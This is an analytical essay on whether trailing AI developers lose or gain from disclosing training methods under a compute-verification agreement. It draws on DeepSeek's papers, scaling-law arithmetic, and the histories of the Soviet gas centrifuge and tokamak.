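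RoseTTAFold appeared as a preprint in June 2021 and in *Science* on 15 July, the day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI, reading from a chart, puts the average accuracy scores at 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, where 100 is a perfect match. It estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half the training compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹. Baek and colleagues, who built RoseTTAFold, suggest that limited hardware may explain part of the accuracy gap. Their chips had too little memory to train the model on large proteins whole, so the team used fragments.

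So a university team got most of the way to matching DeepMind's result in about seven months. Besides knowing that DeepMind had succeeded, the team had the five features to guide its search. According to GeekWire, David Baker, who runs the laboratory, said, "Our work is really based on their advances."

OpenAI gave away less with o1 because it hid the model's reasoning from users, but anyone could see that a model trained to think at length did much better on hard problems. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. On 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview, which it said performed as well as o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning Revealed* gives DeepSeek's figures as 52.5% for R1-Lite-Preview against 44.6% for o1-preview on AIME, and 91.6% against 85.5% on MATH. A user quoted under *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today* found the two models equally good at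 school competition mathematics but found DeepSeek's weaker elsewhere. The full R1 followed in January 2025 and beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

Anthropic may have been much faster. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

These dates probably exaggerate how much the announcement helped. Two weeks is very little time to start from nothing, and DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning before September, which would fit Mark Chen's remark about its independent discoveries. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though Fortune (2025) notes he gave no details. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed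 in Landmark Paper* thinks DeepSeek's recipe probably works without OpenAI's data, because other laboratories have used it successfully.

A declared compute total would give a rival a much vaguer hint than either of these events did. o1 pointed to long reasoning, and DeepMind's talk described the parts of a design. A rival that infers a fivefold advantage from the total may search harder, but it still won't know whether to search in the data, the architecture or the reinforcement learning.

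### How long would a method stay private anyway?

If rivals would soon have found a method themselves, a developer that discloses it loses only the rest of its head start. Past cases suggest that this head start is often short for methods visible in a product.

According to Buck, OpenAI's work on reasoning existed by November 2023 and stayed secret until the release of o1 about ten months later. (Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew.) After the release, rivals needed between two weeks and a few months to catch up. DeepSeek left details out of its account of R1, but this did not protect it for long either. It released R1 in January 2025, and *DAPO*, published on 17 March with code and data, presented a better-performing alternative.

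Other developers may already know a secret that no product reveals. Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. If the leaders already know a trailing developer's unpublished method, disclosing it tells them nothing new.

Overall, Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees he asked gave similar answers. But he was judging how useful inside information is for AI safety. That information includes news of unreleased models and how companies behave, and he considers secret algorithms the least important part of it, so the figure is at best a loose indication of how long a training method stays private. He also expects the delay to grow if one company gets far enough ahead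 that it no longer has to release its best models quickly.

Mertens and colleagues found signs that some advantages last longer. Company-specific differences explained about 14% of the variation in scores across their whole two-and-a-half-year sample. They conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. However, their equation gives each company a single effect for the whole period, so it can't distinguish one lasting secret from a series of short-lived ones.

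The examples are also biased. We know how long OpenAI kept its reasoning method private because the secret eventually came out, but a data recipe that a company has used for three years without anyone noticing would not be on the list.

How much a developer loses through disclosure therefore depends on the method and on when inspectors see it. Suppose they see two methods a month after the developer invents them. If rivals would have found one on their own three months after its invention, the developer loses two months of exclusive use. If the other is a way of cleaning data that would have stayed private for two years, the developer loses 23 months.

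## Who gains more from a disclosed method?

Losing a head start does a developer little harm if its rivals can't use the method, or if they have to hand over something equally good in return. The last two premises of the argument rule out these possibilities by assuming that the leader could use the trailing developer's methods at least as well as their owner does, and that the leader's own disclosure would not make up for the loss.

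Simple arithmetic helps test them. Suppose the leader has 10 units of physical compute, the trailing developer has 1, and each has private methods that multiply its compute by a fixed factor. These numbers are illustrative.

| Who discloses | Leader's gain 2, trailing developer's gain 3 | Leader's gain 5, trailing developer's gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 to 3, a ratio of 6.7 | 50 to 2, a ratio of 25 |
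| Only the trailing developer | 60 to 3, a ratio of 20 | 100 to 2, a ratio of 50 |
| Both | 60 to 6, a ratio of 10 | 100 to 10, a ratio of 10 |

If both sides disclose all their methods, only the hardware ratio still separates them, as in the earlier example with 100 and 30 units of compute. Here that ratio is 10. The side that gained more from its secret methods loses ground, whichever side has fewer chips. Excellent secret methods therefore give a leader as much reason to resist mutual disclosure as they give a trailing developer.

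The lag between Chinese and American models is consistent with both sides having undisclosed efficiency gains of about the same size. If they do, mutual disclosure would leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

One-sided disclosure, by contrast, multiplies the ratio by the trailing developer's own private gain, so the trailing developer loses in both columns of the table, and loses most if its methods are good. Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends largely on what the agreement requires. It holds if inspectors look only at the trailing developer, or if the leader can hide its best methods from them.

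The arithmetic is based on the assumptions that gains multiply, that a method gives the same gain at every scale, and that it works on anyone's hardware. Real methods often violate all three, in ways that don't always favour the leader.

### Methods that overlap

Two good methods often reduce the same waste, so their gains overlap. One example is the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, where multiplication had predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found another overlap within the transformer itself. They undid four changes made since 2017 in a small modern transformer: its activation function, its normalization, its encoding of token positions, and the schedule for the size of its training steps. Undoing the changes one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold.

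Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it don't suit it. Someone who swapped only the engine would blame the old engine for the whole loss and overrate the modern one. The amount of overlap is uncertain, though. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7.

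Suppose the methods overlap, so that two worth 2 and 3 separately are worth 4 together instead of 6. If only the trailing developer discloses, the leader has 40 units of effective compute against 3, a ratio of about 13 rather than 20. Overlap therefore makes one-sided disclosure less harmful. It doesn't change the ratio after mutual disclosure, which is still 10 (40 to 4), because both sides end up with the same methods.

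But the leader gains more. Its effective compute doubles, from 20 to 40, while the trailing developer's rises by a third, from 3 to 4. If the two methods do the same job, the leader replaces its weaker method with the better one, and the trailing developer learns nothing it can use.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

A leader may also get more from a method than its inventor did. The best evidence is a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and measured how prediction error fell as compute increased.

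The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute for either model. The transformer's advantage more than tripled within a range of very small models.

The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each one with a curve of the form

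error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, A is a constant, and the minimum is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how the gain changes with scale: it grows as C to the power (0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 0.39. By that formula, a developer with ten times as much compute gets 2.4 times as much from switching to transformers.

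As a milder example, suppose the gain from the trailing developer's method grows as compute to the power 0.2. A leader with ten times the compute then gains 1.6 times as much, so a method that multiplies the trailing developer's effective compute by 3 multiplies the leader's by about 4.8. If the leader also discloses its own method, which doubles effective compute at any scale, the leader ends up with 95 units of effective compute and the trailing developer with 6, counting the trailing developer's actual compute as one unit. The leader is then about 16 times ahead, compared with 10 times on compute alone.

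A trailing developer can lose in this way even if its private methods were no better than the leader's. The loss is larger if the leader's methods are less useful to a smaller developer.

Most of the methods Gundlach and colleagues tested don't behave like this. The transformer with the four changes undone had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. By the same calculation, a developer with ten times the compute would gain only about 11% more from the four changes. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. Large gains from scale came from the move to transformers and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, both of which were rare events.

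DeepSeek's methods are mostly refinements of the transformer, which suggests that they would be worth about as much to a leader as to DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, because it is hard to get working in tiny models, and instead used a gain of about 2-fold from other studies. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models depends mainly on how small a share of the model is active, but also grows with the compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives that study's estimate as a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and cites another study that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute.

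Reinforcement learning may also favour the larger developer, because a model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. Under GRPO, a weak model that gets every answer in a group wrong learns nothing from that group. Forethought thinks it rather likely that such training works better at larger scale, but says nobody has conclusive evidence.

A trailing developer's data recipe, by contrast, might be less useful to a leader than to its owner. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that a developer with enough compute does best with no filtering. If that is right, there is less reason to treat the recipe as the secret most worth protecting, though this is a single paper, and a recipe usually includes more than discarding documents.

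All these extrapolations are fragile. The largest transformer in the LSTM comparison took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek's V3 took more than ten million times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller, their 3,360-fold estimate of total progress up to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also admit that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

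If the benefit of some methods depends on scale, a trailing developer may not know how valuable its own research is. A method that looks modest in a small test could be very valuable in a run ten times as large. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A developer with few chips would try such a method once and drop it. Its log of failed experiments could then be more useful to the leader than to the developer itself.

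### Falling further behind with better models

The ratio of effective compute measures who is ahead and by how much, but a developer may care more about what its models can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

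They write performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and the curve f represents the quality of the available methods. A new method raises the whole curve, so every developer that has it performs better at its own budget, and the one with the largest budget still performs best.

In their example, a large investor, a secondary company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As methods improve, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can train a model with Capability X, the large investor can train far more capable ones.

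Suppose Capability X takes 5 units of effective compute. In the left-hand column of the table, the trailing developer has 3 units before disclosure and can't reach it. If both developers disclose, the trailing developer has 6 units and can reach it, although the leader's advantage grows from 6.7-fold to 10-fold. If only the trailing developer discloses, it stays at 3 units.

Whether mutual disclosure harms the trailing developer depends on what it wants. A company that needs a competent coding assistant for its home market would rather have 6 units against 60 than 3 against 20. A state that expects its models to fight the leader's models might prefer 3 against 20. Mutual disclosure is a problem for negotiators who want to keep Capability X from spreading, even if both developers like it, because one more party can now train a model with that capability.

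A ceiling on performance also helps the side that is behind. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better method gives the leader almost nothing there, while a weaker developer can still use it to catch up. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this idea into a theorem. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, where both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and methods. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right, the difference between them eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit it usually lasts for good. (It disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow indeed.)

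The gap between the same two models can therefore look smaller or larger depending on who is using them. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours, wants as few mistakes as possible in each piece, and will see less and less difference between the leader's model and a cheap one. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible and will keep noticing the difference.

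Their simplified account of test scores also shows roughly how much the ratios in the table matter. In it, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve its model's error rate. If the leader has 6.7 times as much effective compute as the trailing developer, its model makes about 25% fewer errors. The reduction is 30% with 10 times as much compute and 37% with 20 times as much. So on an ordinary test, even one-sided disclosure would change the comparison less than the jump from 6.7 to 20 suggests, though a buyer choosing between two similar products might still care a lot about the difference between 25% and 37%.

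### Methods built for particular hardware

Several of DeepSeek's methods exist because the H800 exchanges data slowly. A leader with faster links may not need them, and Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) comes close to a direct test. Nvidia's engineers tuned the training of DeepSeek-V3's design for two of the company's own systems:

| | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
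|---|---|---|
| Software for moving tokens to experts | DeepEP, which DeepSeek published | HybridEP, a different library |
| Overlap of traffic with computation | Yes | No |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 368 trillion | 1,048 trillion |

The best setup on the H100 used DeepSeek's library and the kind of overlap that DualPipe provides, but the best setup on the GB200 used neither. A GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with very fast links. DeepSeek had spread the experts of each V3 layer over 64 chips in eight servers. All 64 would fit in a single rack, so tokens would not have to cross the slower network between servers. A leader that trains on such racks would learn little of practical use from DualPipe.

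The underlying problem affects everyone, though. Nvidia reports that, without optimization, moving tokens between experts can take up to 60% of training time in designs like V3's. A leader that still trains on older chips would have wanted DeepSeek's solution.

The H100 figure is also close to what DeepSeek got from its slower H800s, which was about 340 trillion by the usual formula and nearer 390 trillion by Zhao and colleagues' fuller count of operations. The comparison is rough because Nvidia may count operations differently, but it suggests that DeepSeek's workarounds avoided most of the slowdown that the slow links would have caused. Even with those workarounds, each GB200 did almost three times as much useful work as an H800.

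This changes the result. Suppose the trailing developer's gain of 3 consists of a general method worth 1.5 and a workaround worth 2 that is useless on the leader's hardware. If both sides disclose, the leader has 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30 units and the trailing developer has 3 × 2 = 6. The ratio falls from 6.7 to 5. The trailing developer gains ground, even though it had the larger private gain, because it can use everything the leader discloses while the leader can use only the general method.

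The leader's methods can be just as specific. Software written for a rack of 72 chips with fast links does little for a company that can't buy one. If the leader's methods gave the trailing developer a gain of only 1.2 instead of 2, the totals would be 30 and 3.6, and the leader would be 8.3 times ahead. Export controls make a smaller gain more likely because they keep the two sides on different hardware.

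DeepSeek's tuning for Huawei's Ascend chips is an extreme case of a method that a leader can't use. Its changes to the model itself are much easier to use on other hardware, since a way of compressing the attention cache is a set of equations that don't depend on any one chip. When DeepSeek released V4, Nvidia had instructions ready the same day for running it on Blackwell chips. Nvidia reported that V4-Pro produced over 150 tokens per second for each user on a GB200 NVL72, with 30 times the performance per watt of the older H200 at a similar speed. These are Nvidia's figures for its own product, and they cover running a model, not training one. Still, anyone with Blackwell chips gets V4's savings in memory and arithmetic in addition to the gains from better hardware.

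### What rivals did with DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek's publications are a rough natural experiment, because they gave every competitor the same methods for free. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems", as Fortune (2025) reported. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, predicted that American and Chinese laboratories would soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods they had not already found to training runs costing billions. He expected them to spend the savings on smarter models, which is the performance effect. But he thought American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs through their own progress, not by copying.

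The designs of open-weight models show some of what happened next. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogues them up to late November 2026. These are some of the larger ones:

| Developer | Release | Attention and related design |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | February 2026 | DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention |
| Tencent | August 2026 | Latent and sparse attention, with a variant of hyper-connections |
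| Xiaomi | September 2026 | Sparse attention, without latent attention |
| Mistral | October 2026 | Latent attention and a modified form of sparse attention |
| Moonshot | November 2026 | Latent and sparse attention in about a quarter of the layers |
| Baidu | November 2026 | Latent, sparse and heavily compressed attention, with manifold-constrained hyper-connections |
| Google | April 2026 | Grouped-query attention |
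| Nvidia | June 2026 | Mostly Mamba-2 layers, with some grouped-query attention |
| Thinking Machines | July 2026 | Grouped-query attention |
| Meta | October 2026 | Grouped-query attention |

Grouped-query attention, the older method, saves memory by having several heads share keys and values. Raschka describes it as the new standard. Mamba-2 is a different kind of layer that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text.

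Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's attention methods widely and sometimes quickly. Baidu's model uses two ideas from the V4 paper, which had come out about six months earlier. Several of these companies, Tencent above all, are far richer than DeepSeek. By contrast, the American models in the table don't use latent attention, though the chipmaker AMD has put it in a small model, Instella-MoE.

Mistral, a French company, is the best-known Western adopter, but it is not a leader in compute. According to The Decoder, it trained its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, not many more than the 2,048 H800s used to train V3. The two models are also close in size. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active, and V3 has 671 billion, with 37 billion active. Sarvam, an Indian developer, also uses latent attention.

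DeepSeek's openness most clearly benefits other developers with limited access to chips, including its competitors in China. They have the same shortage of memory and bandwidth that led DeepSeek to these methods. Helping competitors is a commercial problem for DeepSeek, but if the contest is between China and the United States, publication seems to have helped the trailing side as a group.

Meta's model shows why a leader might do without latent attention. Of its 62 layers, 46 cache only a window of recent tokens. The cache for the other 16 grows with the text, by about 64 kibibytes per token if every layer stores the same amount per token, compared with 69 for V3. A rival's method adds little when a developer has achieved similar cache growth by another method, as Meta has.

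Nvidia is the best-documented American adopter. Besides building DeepEP into its training software, it adopted multi-token prediction, which V3 used to predict two tokens at a time. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) cites both DeepSeek-V3 and the original proposal by Gloeckle and colleagues for the technique. In a test on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters, adding it improved results in general knowledge, coding and mathematics, and about 97% of the first two predicted tokens were correct. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using it in every stage of training, then training the predictor further on text the model had generated, because that is the kind of text it has to predict in use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites DeepSeek's paper on balancing experts, though a citation alone doesn't prove that Nvidia used the method.

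DeepSeek showed that multi-token prediction, a technique invented elsewhere, worked in a very large model, which saved others the risk of testing it themselves. Nvidia is an unusual adopter because it gives its training software away to sell chips. Any leading developer that trains on Nvidia hardware can get DeepSeek's communication code through that software without reading DeepSeek's papers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their best models secret, so this evidence does not settle which methods they use. Google's open models may differ from Gemini, and a company could use latent attention in its flagship model for years without outsiders knowing. The catalogue is good evidence that DeepSeek's methods helped other trailing developers, but weak evidence that they did not help the leaders.

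The size of the capability gap might be more informative. On Epoch AI's index, it roughly tripled in the ten months after R1 appeared, as we would expect if the leaders adopted DeepSeek's methods and applied them to more chips. But the gap is narrowest just after a trailing developer releases a strong model, and the leaders were also spending far more on compute that year. In the first half of 2026, the lag was fairly short again, after another year of DeepSeek papers. Nobody can observe how the gap would have changed if DeepSeek had published nothing.

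It can still rule out very large effects. Amodei writes that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. If a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 1.2x improvement equals less than a month of progress, a 2x improvement about three months, and a 10x improvement about ten months. Estimates of the Chinese lag have ranged from four to 14 months, so a transfer worth one to three months would be too small to detect, but one worth ten months would be noticeable. If DeepSeek's papers had given the leaders a tenfold gain that they could not have found themselves, a lag of about four months in early 2026 would be very hard to explain.

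## What happened when the Soviet Union's methods reached the West?

DeepSeek's best-known papers are only about two years old, so it is too early to see what a richer rival eventually does with a poorer rival's method. Two Soviet inventions have a longer record. The design of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, reached the United States in 1957 through a former prisoner of war who remembered it. Western laboratories embraced the tokamak, a machine for fusion research, after Soviet scientists let a British team measure it in 1969.

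We can't infer from two famous cases how often disclosure helps the richer side, because people write histories of methods that changed an industry. They seldom write about techniques that reached the West and proved useless, or that never left the Soviet Union. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the richer side always gains most, and the centrifuge is nearly one.

### A method the leader had given up on

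Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons need around 90% uranium-235. The rest of natural uranium is chemically identical and about 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to sort molecules by a tiny difference in weight.

The older process, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each stage raises the ratio of light to heavy atoms by at most 0.4%, a separation factor of 1.004, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Getting from 0.7% to 90% means raising that ratio about 1,250-fold, which takes at least about 1,800 stages, and compressors have to push the gas through each one. By 1945 the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according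 to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

A gas centrifuge spins gas in a tall cylinder, and the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Its separation factor is typically 1.2 to 1.5, so a plant needs a few dozen stages. Wood and colleagues put its power use at about 160 watts per square metre, compared with 10,000 for diffusion.

The United States had tried centrifuges first. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes with one in 1934, and in 1941 the American bomb effort gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). But the bearings were unreliable. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes a test machine that started in August 1943 and crashed that December after its lubricant leaked. Three weeks later the project's managers dropped centrifuges in favour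 of diffusion. In 1951 a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, advised against reviving centrifuges because they could not compete with the diffusion plants on cost.

Meanwhile a group of German, Austrian and Soviet scientists, some of them prisoners, solved the bearing problem. They balanced the cylinder on the tip of a needle, held it loosely enough that it could settle into its own axis of rotation, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. Wellerstein, drawing on later work by Kemp, stresses that all the engineering involved was older than the American bomb project. The United States lacked the method because it had stopped looking once it had another one that worked.

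### Out of the Soviet Union in one man's head

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist and prisoner of war, had led the mechanical work. The Soviet Union released him in 1956. According to Wellerstein, he and his colleagues had persuaded the Soviets to let them go early in return for help selling centrifuges in Europe, so the methods did not simply leak.

American naval intelligence came across Zippe by chance while questioning returning scientists. In 1957 the AEC brought him to Washington under a false name, and its experts questioned him for a day in a hotel. They then paid him $10,000 to reproduce the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia. He arrived in August 1958 and, Kemp writes, had a working copy in less than a year. The Soviets had not let him take any notes, but he later said, "I had it in my head" (Electricity Forum, *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*).

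The AEC's contractor Union Carbide then tried to estimate what such knowledge was worth to other countries. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises its figures from 1964 for the time needed to build a small secret plant:

| Country | On its own | With some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|
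| Advanced industry, such as Sweden or Japan | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry, such as Brazil or India | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt or Peru | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

These forecasts were rough, and four years earlier the company had estimated five years for the first group. But it evidently thought that technical knowledge saved an advanced country more time than a less advanced one, which supports the idea that the stronger party gains more from a disclosed method. In the forecasts, the least advanced countries could build a plant only with technical knowledge and outside help.

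### Why the United States gained so little

If the stronger party gets more out of a method, the United States should have gained most of all. It had the money, the engineers, the inventor and a working copy before the Soviet Union had built its first large centrifuge plant. Dates from Kemp and from Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, show what each side did:

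| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Orders a pilot plant with 2,435 centrifuges | |
| 1959 | | Has a working copy of the Soviet machine |
| 1960 | Orders a large plant | Starts a development programme |
| 1962–64 | Opens the large plant in three phases | Tests stronger materials and larger machines |
| 1971–75 | Installs its fifth generation in large numbers | Starts long reliability tests |
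| 1977 | | Congress approves a commercial plant |
| 1985 | Is installing its sixth generation | Cancels the plant |

American engineers greatly improved the machine. The copy of Zippe's centrifuge produced about 0.4 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment output) a year in 1961. A larger American model produced 30 in 1967, and the machines for the commercial plant were supposed to produce 200. Kemp judges that the United States overtook the rest of the world in performance per machine. Yet by the time the government cancelled the plant, it had spent $2.6 billion and installed only 3,000 centrifuges. At 200 units each, they would have provided about 7% of the planned capacity.

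The United States kept using diffusion mainly because it already had diffusion plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enriching a batch of uranium costs 60 in an old diffusion plant, mostly for electricity, and 70 in a new centrifuge plant, with 15 to run the plant and 55 to pay off its construction. The owner of the old plant will keep it, because its construction is already paid for. A country with no plant would have to pay for building a diffusion plant on top of the 60, so it will choose centrifuges. A far better method can therefore be worth little to the richest party for as long as that party's old equipment works.

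Kemp's account of the cancellation fits this. Demand for enriched uranium grew more slowly than the government had forecast, and extending the diffusion plants was a cheaper way to meet it. Critics also accused the centrifuge programme of bad management. Doubts about the economics went back to 1960, when the AEC started its programme. Its production division wanted only a small project to test how a group of linked centrifuges would perform, and the commission seems to have agreed.

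But the Soviet Union also had large diffusion plants, and by the early 1990s it had finished replacing them with centrifuges, stacked in several layers in the old buildings. Bukharin reports that electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled, so each unit of enrichment took 20 to 30 times less electricity. Old plants therefore can't be the whole explanation. Soviet planners also chose short, simple centrifuges that their factories could make in huge numbers, while American engineers chose a machine over 12 metres long. The Soviet choice got centrifuges into service decades earlier.

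Secrecy may have slowed the Americans as well. The AEC began to classify centrifuge work in 1960, although companies such as General Electric wanted to develop it openly. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) cites a count from late 1966 of 495 Americans with clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Zippe turned down an offer to join the secret programme and become an American citizen, and went back to Europe. It's hard to say how much secrecy slowed the work, since West Germany and the Netherlands soon classified their own work at American request and still built plants.

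### Who used the centrifuge

West Germany and the Netherlands wanted reactor fuel without depending on the United States, and neither had a diffusion plant to protect. They and Britain signed a treaty in March 1970 and founded the enrichment company Urenco the next year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Zippe had worked on centrifuges with the German firm Degussa since 1956, and his designs probably helped Urenco a good deal. But Kemp notes that German and Dutch groups were already claiming in 1953 that they would soon beat diffusion on cost. They might have developed competitive centrifuges without Zippe, though later.

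The Soviet Union profited from its invention even though others had it. It signed its first enrichment contract with a Western country, France, in 1971. Three years later the AEC, short of capacity, temporarily stopped taking new orders, which made the Soviet offer more attractive. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig 2011) estimates that the Soviet Union had supplied Western Europe with 40 million units of enrichment by the end of 1988. In 2004 Bukharin put Russia's costs at perhaps $20 per unit, against about $70 in the United States, which was still running a diffusion plant in 2008. Cheap Russian electricity and labour explain some of the difference. Disclosure did hurt the Soviet Union somewhat, because Urenco became a competitor, but its richest rival, the United States, did not take the market from it.

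Other countries got the method from Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, copied Urenco designs in the mid-1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Neither Moscow nor Washington had wanted the method to spread this way. American officials had seen the danger by 1960 and spent that summer persuading their allies to classify whatever they developed next. A senator asked how secret a method could be if the Russians already knew it. John McCone, who chaired the AEC, conceded that control might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying". Burr concludes that the resulting agreement lasted but could not stop Khan.

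Sharing also made it hard to tell who owned what. Britain and the United States had exchanged centrifuge information in the early 1960s. When Britain planned a centrifuge plant with the Germans and the Dutch, the United States threatened to end all such exchanges unless it could check that the British design contained no American secrets. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *More on Centrifuge History* that the British thought their design was better and worried that the Americans would claim parts of it. The Americans eventually let the design pass. Krige (2012) argues in *Hybrid knowledge* that years of face-to-face work had produced knowledge with no clear nationality. A trailing AI developer could face the same trouble, because once a leader has seen its methods, neither side can easily prove which of them had an idea first.

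### Opening up to be believed

The Soviet Union deliberately gave foreigners access to the tokamak. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a ring. Part of the magnetic field comes from an electric current run through the plasma. Princeton, the leading American fusion laboratory, was working on the stellarator, which relies on external coils instead. Neither design was a secret by the 1960s.

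At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet scientists announced temperatures in their T-3 tokamak far above any achieved in the West. The result was good, but Western laboratories would not take the Soviet team's word for it. Mike Forrest, one of the British scientists who later went to Moscow, recalls in ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* that they reacted "with considerable skepticism".

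The British could settle the matter because they had spent five years measuring plasmas with lasers. Electrons in a plasma scatter laser light and shift its colour, and the faster they move, the wider the spread of colours. Measuring the spread gives the temperature without anything touching the plasma. Britain had a team ready less than six months after the conference. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the Soviets wanted confirmation of their numbers, and the British wanted a spectacular test for their technique. The Soviets admitted the team to the Kurchatov Institute, which also housed the Soviet nuclear weapons programme.

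In 1969 the British visitors measured a temperature of about 10 million °C and published the result in *Nature* the same year, according to *Mission to Moscow* by UKAEA, the British atomic energy authority. Princeton then rebuilt its main stellarator as a tokamak and produced plasma in it eight months after the proposal. *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971) describes how the engineers turned the racetrack-shaped machine into a circular one. It ran from 1970 to 1974 and was the first tokamak in the United States, according to Fusion Energy Base's *ST*. Princeton also wanted to test the Soviet claim for itself, so it might have converted the machine even without the British trip.

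Western researchers already knew how a tokamak worked but had not thought it worth copying. The visitors' temperature measurement changed their minds because they trusted it. Similarly, other laboratories learned from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing. A trailing developer that proves its efficiency to a sceptical rival may therefore reveal something useful even if it doesn't explain its methods.

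The richer West then pulled ahead. In 1978 *Physics Today* announced that Princeton was about to report a temperature of 6.5 kiloelectronvolts, or about 75 million °C. That figure is for ions and the British one was for electrons, so the comparison is loose. Culham's *Reaching for the stars* recounts that Britain concentrated on tokamaks from the 1970s and hosted JET, the large European one. The Soviet Union gave up its lead in temperature, but it had no market or weapon that depended on that lead. In return, most of the field adopted its scientists' design, the kind of recognition DeepSeek's founder hopes to get from publishing.

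### Copying was quick and adoption was not

In both cases the richer side had a working copy within a year of starting, but only Princeton had a reason to use it. Its stellarator was meant to reach higher temperatures, and became much less useful once another design did that better. The coils and power supplies could be reused, so switching was fairly cheap. America's diffusion plants still produced enriched uranium after the Soviet invention, and building a centrifuge plant from scratch would have cost billions.

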